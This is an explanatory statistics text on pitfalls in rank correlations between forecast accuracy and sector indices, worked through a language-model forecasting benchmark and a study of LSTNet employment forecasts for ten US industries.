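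The equivalent test for sectors is to rank them by SMAPE in two periods that don't overlap. The correlation between the two rankings limits how strongly either one can correlate with anything else. If the rankings from two separate years have a ρ of 0.4, even a perfect measure of underlying difficulty would correlate only about √0.4, or 0.63, with the ranking from a single year. With ten sectors, that would not be significant. An analyst who finds a weak correlation between accuracy and volatility should check whether the accuracy ranking is stable before concluding that volatility doesn't matter.

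### Holding a third variable fixed

Two rankings can agree because both depend on something else. Partial rank correlation removes the influence of a third variable. The analyst ranks the sectors on all three, fits a straight line that predicts the ranks on x from the ranks on z, does the same for y, and correlates the two sets of residuals, the parts that z does not predict. The result follows directly from the three ordinary correlations:

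ρ(x, y given z) = [ρ(x, y) − ρ(x, z)·ρ(y, z)] / √{[1 − ρ(x, z)²]·[1 − ρ(y, z)²]}

Suppose SMAPE has a correlation of 0.6 with some index of the sectors and 0.8 with volatility, and the index has a correlation of 0.7 with volatility. The partial correlation between SMAPE and the index, controlling for volatility, is (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.09. Volatility explains almost all of the apparent relationship.

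Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim*, where they tested how well 24 language models forecast events in three simulators: a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic model. They run a simulation to a certain point, give the language model a written report on its state, and ask for forecasts. They then replay the simulation from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random numbers, to get nearly exact probabilities for each outcome. A model's score is its loss minus the loss of these probabilities, which is treated as the lowest attainable. That minimum is slightly too strict, because the replays start from the full state of the simulation and the language models see only the report.

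Lee and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect skill at forecasting real events by comparing a combined score with FutureEval, a leaderboard for language models run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Over the 18 models on both lists, ρ was 0.90. But a more capable model is likely to do better on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises many other tests in a single number, had a correlation of 0.89 with FutureEval. With the index held fixed, the correlation between the simulated and real forecasting scores fell to 0.59. The partial correlation formula gives 0.58 if the correlation between the index and the combined score is 0.86, its value over all 24 models.

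| Leaderboard | Models in common | ρ with the simulation score | ρ with the capability index held fixed | 95% interval for the partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.49 |

All three intervals include zero, so the estimate of 0.59 is compatible with anything from no specific forecasting skill to a great deal of it. Lee and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive. The intervals come from resampling the models as if they were independent, but several belong to the same family, such as GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

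Measurement error in the third variable causes a bias in the other direction. If the index is only a rough measure of general capability, holding it fixed removes only part of capability's influence, and some of the remaining 0.59 is still due to capability. Similarly, an estimate of a sector's volatility from 16 quarters is noisy, so a partial correlation that controls for it will usually still include some of the effect of volatility.

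## Reading a rank correlation between accuracy and a sector index: ten US industries

In *Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet*, Abbouchi, Davila and colleagues (2025) forecast employment in ten US industries and built an index of each industry's "employment health". Ranking the industries by the index and by forecast error gives almost the same order (ρ = 0.95). Abbouchi and colleagues conclude that the index captures how difficult each industry is to forecast, and that it may be a "meaningful proxy for employment health and predictability". The paper reports enough data for readers to test that conclusion.

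### The forecasts and the index

The data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, run from 2006 to 2024, and include seven indicators for each industry: employment, weekly hours, earnings, unemployment, job openings, hires and separations. The forecasting model is LSTNet, a neural network that detects short patterns across the indicators, uses a memory component to capture longer ones, and adds a simple linear forecast from the latest values. It takes in 30 time steps and predicts the next seven.

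The agency publishes monthly figures, and Abbouchi and colleagues interpolated them to get weekly ones. This makes the task easier than real forecasting. Suppose employment is 100 in March and 104 in April, and straight-line interpolation fills in 101, 102 and 103 for the weeks between. A model given 101 and 102 can extend the line to 104, but nobody could have calculated the value 101 before the April figure came out.

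The index ranks industries higher if they have low volatility, sustained growth and little turnover. According to Abbouchi and colleagues, it combines the smoothed volatility of the model's own predictions with facts about the industry, such as separation rates and hiring stability. They report each industry's rank but not the formula or the index values.

The paper introduces ρ as a test of whether the model ranks industries correctly by employment growth, which would require comparing predicted and actual ranks. The ρ it reports compares the index with SMAPE instead. The abstract describes this result as agreement between the index and actual employment volatility, but the paper does not report a correlation with volatility.

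### Reproducing the 0.95

| Industry | Index rank | SMAPE | SMAPE rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial activities | 1 | 13.42% | 2 | 1 |
| Education and health | 2 | 13.08% | 1 | 1 |
| Professional services | 3 | 16.94% | 3 | 0 |
| Construction | 4 | 21.44% | 5 | 1 |
| Transportation and utilities | 5 | 32.96% | 6 | 1 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 6 | 18.13% | 4 | 4 |
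| Other services | 7 | 33.72% | 7 | 0 |
| Information | 8 | 41.09% | 8 | 0 |
| Manufacturing | 9 | 51.32% | 9 | 0 |
| Natural resources | 10 | 52.94% | 10 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 8, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 8)/(10 × 99) = 0.95, as published. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.99.

The published p-value of 0.0000228 matches the usual t approximation, but the exact value is larger. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten industries, 196 have squared rank differences that sum to 8 or less, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.00011. With either p-value, chance is a poor explanation of the agreement. But the test only rejects the hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated, and two rankings that both depend on an industry's volatility would be related anyway.

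The SMAPEs are for normalised data, not numbers of jobs. Education and health has 26.9 million employees, so a 13% error in the number of jobs would be 3.5 million, which is implausibly large for a forecast a few weeks ahead. The ten SMAPEs average 29.5%, but Abbouchi and colleagues give an average of 26.7%. They describe 26.7% both as the average over industries and as the result for one combined forecast of the whole market, which may explain the difference.

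### A forecast with no trained model gets the same order

Two other sets of published errors show what the index has in common with SMAPE: the model's MAE and mean squared error (MSE), and the errors of what Abbouchi and colleagues call an oracle. At every step, the oracle predicts the mean of the actual values in the forecast window. It needs no training and can't be used in practice, but its error measures how much an industry's values move within the window.

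| Industry, in index order | Model's MAE | Model's MSE | Oracle's RMSE | Oracle's SMAPE | Model's SMAPE ÷ oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial activities | 0.112 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 6.92% | 1.94 |
| Education and health | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.088 | 9.67% | 1.35 |
| Professional services | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.087 | 9.52% | 1.78 |
| Construction | 0.128 | 0.045 | 0.104 | 12.43% | 1.72 |
| Transportation and utilities | 0.231 | 0.165 | 0.184 | 12.12% | 2.72 |
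| Leisure and hospitality | 0.140 | 0.279 | 0.380 | 12.66% | 1.43 |
| Other services | 0.233 | 0.427 | 0.455 | 15.06% | 2.24 |
| Information | 0.205 | 0.138 | 0.173 | 23.60% | 1.74 |
| Manufacturing | 0.144 | 0.057 | 0.157 | 15.54% | 3.30 |
| Natural resources | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 20.08% | 2.64 |
| **ρ with index rank** | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The oracle's SMAPE has a ρ of 0.94 with the index, nearly the same as the trained model's 0.95. We can therefore learn very little about LSTNet from the agreement between the index and SMAPE. The simplest explanation is that the index mostly ranks the industries by how unsteady they are, and that SMAPE is high in unsteady industries whichever forecaster is used.

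The correlation is weaker for the other error measures, at 0.81 for the model's MAE and 0.69 for its MSE or RMSE, which rank the industries in the same order. The 0.95 therefore depends partly on the choice of SMAPE. Leisure and manufacturing have almost the same MAE, 0.140 and 0.144, but SMAPEs of 18% and 51%. On normalised data, SMAPE also depends on how close the values are to the historical mean, and the index follows this closeness too. In the clearest case, natural resources, the oracle has the fourth-smallest RMSE but the second-largest SMAPE, and the index ranks the industry last.

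The oracle is an imperfect measure of unsteadiness because it includes predictable movement in the error. An industry that grew by exactly 0.1 standard deviations at every step would be easy to forecast, but its oracle RMSE would be 0.2. The oracle also isn't a true limit on accuracy, since a forecast that follows the slope can beat a flat line through the mean.

### Two ways to remove the unsteadiness

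If the index reflected more than volatility, it should still correlate with accuracy after adjusting for volatility. The obvious adjustment is to divide the model's SMAPE by the oracle's, as in the last column of the table. This leaves a ρ of 0.49, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.87, so the correlation isn't significant with ten industries.

The alternative is a partial rank correlation, which holds the oracle's SMAPE fixed. The three ordinary correlations are 0.95 between the model's SMAPE and the index, 0.94 between the oracle's SMAPE and the index, and 0.88 between the two SMAPEs. The partial correlation is 0.77, with an approximate interval from 0.11 to 0.96. An analyst who reported only this result would conclude that most of the relationship had survived, whereas the first result alone would suggest that it had mostly gone.

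Dividing a model's SMAPE by the oracle's assumes that the two should be proportional, and it adjusts SMAPE but not the index. Financial activities has the second-lowest SMAPE, but its oracle's SMAPE is so low that its ratio is only sixth-lowest. The index ranks it first, so it accounts for 25 of the 84 points of squared rank difference. Division also tends to overcorrect here, because industries low on the index have a large oracle SMAPE, which makes their ratios small and pushes ρ down.

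The partial correlation removes the part predicted by the oracle's ranks from both the SMAPE ranks and the index ranks. This leaves only 23% of the variance in the SMAPE ranks and 12% in the index ranks, so the result is sensitive to small differences in the oracle's SMAPE. If education and professional services swapped places in the oracle's ranking, and leisure swapped with transportation, the partial correlation would fall from 0.77 to 0.60. The first swap would need a change of 0.15 percentage points in the oracle's SMAPE, and the second a change of 0.54.

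Partial correlation also tends to undercorrect here, because the oracle is only a rough measure of unsteadiness. Sorjonen, Falkstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of residual confounding*, give a formula for the problem. Let r be the correlation between a variable X and the measured control, and q the correlation between the measured control and the true one. With the measured control held fixed, the expected standardised effect of X on the true control is

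r(1 − q²) / [q(1 − r²)]

The remaining effect is zero only if r is 0 or q is 1. In the industry data r is 0.94, so even an oracle that correlated at 0.95 with true unsteadiness would leave an effect of about 0.8. The index would still contain a lot of information about unsteadiness after the adjustment.

Suppose the index ranked the industries exactly by their true unsteadiness, and the two SMAPEs were separate noisy measures of that unsteadiness, each with a correlation of 0.94 with it. The two SMAPEs would then have a correlation of 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88 with each other, which matches the observed figure. The partial correlation between the model's SMAPE and the index would be 0.68, close to the observed 0.77, even though only unsteadiness connects them.

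So 0.49 is probably too low and 0.77 too high as an estimate of what the index adds. Applied to RMSE, the same two methods give about −0.1 for the ratio and 0.52 for the partial correlation, so the choice of error measure matters as much as the choice of method. Ten industries are too few to distinguish 0.49 from 0.77. An interval around 0.77 would exclude 0.49 only with about 26 independent sectors, and sectors of one economy are not independent.

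### The persistence baseline

Abbouchi and colleagues also compare LSTNet with a naive forecast, which they call a persistence model. They report that LSTNet beat it in every industry, and LSTNet's SMAPE is indeed much lower in each one.

| Industry, in index order | Persistence RMSE | Persistence SMAPE | LSTNet's SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial activities | 1.06 | 196.6% | 13.4% |
| Education and health | 0.87 | 148.5% | 13.1% |
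| Professional services | 1.00 | 160.8% | 16.9% |
| Construction | 1.01 | 170.2% | 21.4% |
| Transportation and utilities | 1.06 | 183.7% | 33.0% |
| Leisure and hospitality | 1.00 | 166.2% | 18.1% |
| Other services | 1.05 | 176.5% | 33.7% |
| Information | 0.90 | 140.3% | 41.1% |
| Manufacturing | 0.66 | 120.4% | 51.3% |
| Natural resources | 1.06 | 197.6% | 52.9% |

The table doesn't support their claim that persistence works reasonably well in stable sectors and much worse in volatile ones such as information. Persistence has its two lowest SMAPEs in manufacturing and information, which rank ninth and eighth on the index, and its second-highest in financial activities, which ranks first. Its ρ with the index is −0.09.

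The errors are also strangely large. Eight of the ten SMAPEs are above the 144% expected from pairs of random numbers centred on zero. A forecast that repeats the last value should do far better on these data, because interpolated weekly values lie close to their neighbours.

The study's average RMSE of 0.97 and average SMAPE of 166% suggest that the forecasts were nearly constant and close to the mean. Normalised data have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. On such data, repeating the last value would give an RMSE of 1.41 and a SMAPE of 144% if successive values were unrelated, or 1.00 and 118% if they had a correlation of 0.5. A constant forecast a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean would have an RMSE of 1.00 and an expected SMAPE of about 167%.

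The baseline therefore seems to have behaved like a forecast near the historical mean. This is an inference from two columns of errors, and it assumes that the spread in the test period was close to 1. The published figures can't show the cause, which could be as simple as a value on the wrong scale. The inference would also explain why manufacturing's SMAPE is so high for its MAE. If the baseline forecast the mean, its RMSE measures how far an industry's values were from the mean, and this distance was smallest in manufacturing. Values close to the mean produce high SMAPEs.

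A forecast near the mean is a weak benchmark for employment, which drifts slowly. Beating it shows that LSTNet uses recent data, but not that it does better than repeating the last value. A fair test would compare LSTNet with this last-value forecast in the original units. For interpolated data, it should also include a forecast that extends the line through the last two values, which exploits the interpolation without any training.

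### Mistaking a shared cause for a link

Unsteadiness in the ten industries is an example of a common cause. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives a better-known example. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, with a correlation of 0.79, and some people took this as evidence that eating chocolate helps produce laureates.

The first remedy is to score a no-skill forecast, such as a flat line or a naive forecast, against the same index. If its correlation is as high as the model's, the index does not track anything specific to the model. A partial correlation can then test particular causes, and is most informative when it rules one out. In the ten industries, size has a ρ of −0.61 with SMAPE and −0.56 with index rank, so larger industries tend to have lower errors and better ranks. Holding size fixed lowers the correlation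 between SMAPE and the index only from 0.95 to 0.93, so size does not explain it.

When a control variable is measured imprecisely, Sorjonen and colleagues suggest switching the roles of the variables to see whether the interpretation still makes sense. In their sample of 4,654 Americans, people with richer parents had higher academic degrees than others with the same measured cognitive ability (a standardised effect of 0.19), which some researchers interpret as discrimination against people from poorer families. But people with richer parents also had higher ability than others with the same degree (0.26), which by the same logic would be discrimination against the rich. Imperfect measurement of all three variables explains both results.

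The same switch is possible with the industries. With the model's SMAPE held fixed, the index still has a partial correlation of 0.70 with the oracle's SMAPE. The index is therefore about as strongly related to unsteadiness when accuracy is held fixed as it is to accuracy when unsteadiness is held fixed. These correlations give no reason to think the index measures accuracy in particular.

Measuring the control variable more accurately also helps. The derivations and simulations in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* contradict an earlier suggestion that a more reliable control might sometimes make the adjustment worse. For sectors, this means estimating volatility from as many past periods as possible instead of one test window.

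### Mistaking a shared denominator for a finding

Accuracy and sector size often share a component, because a percentage error is divided by the sector's size. In 1897 Karl Pearson warned that ratios with a common denominator are correlated even if their numerators are unrelated. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, he found a correlation of around 0.5 between x/z and y/z when x, y and z are unrelated and equally variable. This happens because the logs of the two ratios, ln x − ln z and ln y − ln z, both contain ln z, which accounts for half of the variance of each.

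The effect is stronger when one variable is the denominator itself. If errors measured in jobs were unrelated to sector size, and the logs of both had the same variance, the log of the percentage error would have a correlation of −0.71 with the log of size.

The official projections for 16 sectors from 2014 to 2024 show how much the denominator matters. The three correlations below use the errors BLS published.

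| Error of the projection | ρ with actual employment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| In jobs | 0.58 |
| In percent of actual employment | −0.44 |
| Relative to the trend line's error | −0.04 |

Large sectors had larger errors in jobs but smaller errors in percent, because errors grew with size but less than proportionally. An analyst could use the first result to argue that size makes forecasting harder, or the second to argue that it makes forecasting easier. Both calculations are correct. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, call such correlations tautological and say that they are neither erroneous nor biased as statistics. The mistake is to give them a causal explanation, such as better management of large sectors.

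Berrie and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram that includes the components of every calculated variable, so that any shared component is visible. A comparison across sectors can avoid a shared component by dividing by something that does not contain the other variable in the correlation. The trend line's error is a suitable divisor here, and using it leaves almost no correlation between size and accuracy (ρ = −0.04). But with 16 sectors, that result is still compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

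Growth rates can have the same problem. Growth is the later value minus the earlier one, so a sector whose starting figure was too low by chance will seem to have grown fast. Berrie and colleagues trace this warning to Oldham in 1962. An analyst who ranks sectors by growth and by starting level should take the starting level from a separate source or an earlier year.

### Testing an index on the forecasts that produced it

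The index of employment health depends partly on how volatile the model's predictions are. Suppose two industries both have employment of 100 in every period. The model predicts 100 every time for the first and alternates between 90 and 110 for the second. The second industry has a SMAPE of about 10% instead of 0%, and its volatile predictions also give it a lower rank on the index. The accuracy and index rankings agree perfectly even though employment in the two industries is identical, because the same forecast errors worsened both scores.

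Makin and Orban de Xivry call the general mistake circular analysis and recommend building a measure on one set of data and testing it on another. They also advise being suspicious of correlations that seem too high for the reliability of the measures. A ρ of 0.95 between a health index and the errors in one test period is suspiciously high, because the errors would probably change somewhat in another period.

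Calculating the sector index before making any forecasts, as Feistel and colleagues did with SVD entropy and the crest factor, avoids this problem. Neither feature uses the forecasts, so an erratic model cannot raise both the index and the forecast error.

*Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) does the same with a score for series that have several input variables. For each stretch of past data, the method finds the most similar other stretches and checks whether the values that followed moved in similar directions. The score is 1 if similar pasts always led to similar futures, and close to 0 if the futures were unrelated. It was 1 for simulated series without noise, about 0.77 for series with some noise, and near 0 for pure noise.

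The score was calculated on the training data and compared with a competitive model's performance on the test data. The main performance measure was the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which does not depend on the level or spread of the series. The score's correlation with performance was 0.961 for weather data and 0.827 for flu rates. These figures are better evidence than the 0.95 for the ten industries, because the model's mistakes could not affect the score and the performance measure has no denominator that gets close to zero.

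For the ten industries, an analyst could calculate the volatility of actual employment up to a certain date, combine it with turnover and the other indicators, and correlate the resulting index with the errors after that date. This would remove the circularity, but the analyst would still need the oracle check, since an index of past volatility can correlate with SMAPE simply because both measure unsteadiness.

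### Pooling groups that differ

Two groups that differ on both variables can produce a strong correlation even if there is none within either group. Suppose five service sectors take the first five ranks on both variables, five goods-producing sectors take the last five, and the order within each group is random. The expected ρ across all ten sectors is 0.76, above the 0.65 threshold for significance.

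Other services, information, manufacturing and natural resources are the last four industries on both the index and the SMAPE ranking. If the order within those four and within the other six were random, ρ would still average 0.73. The data suggested this split, so it doesn't prove that the groups are real, but it shows that a rough division into easy and hard sectors can produce most of a high ρ.

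Mixing totals with their parts has a similar effect. Wang, Klee and Roos (2025), in *Time Series Forecastability Measures*, tested whether a score calculated before any forecasting predicts accuracy on the M5 retail data. Their spectral predictability score is high when a few regular cycles account for most of a series' movement. The absolute correlation between this score and the weighted percentage error was about 0.9, but the comparison included total sales, product categories, departments and single products.

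The average score on daily data was 0.37 for the total, 0.36 for categories, 0.34 for departments and 0.25 for products. Percentage errors grow from totals to single products. The correlation of 0.9 may therefore mainly show that products are harder to forecast than totals, which a planner already knows. It would be more useful to know whether the score can identify the harder products among thousands, which only a correlation within the product level can show.

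Counting the same sector several times is another form of pooling. Makin and Orban de Xivry give an example with ten people measured twice. An ordinary correlation across ten observations must reach 0.63 to be significant, but wrongly counting the repeated measurements as 20 observations lowers the threshold to 0.44. Ten sectors forecast by two models, or in two years, likewise count as ten observations.

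The remedy is to calculate the correlation separately within each group, model or year. If a single figure is needed, Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest converting each correlation to z, averaging the results, and judging the average by the number of independent units. With ten sectors in two groups of five, neither group is usually large enough to show anything but a nearly perfect rank order.
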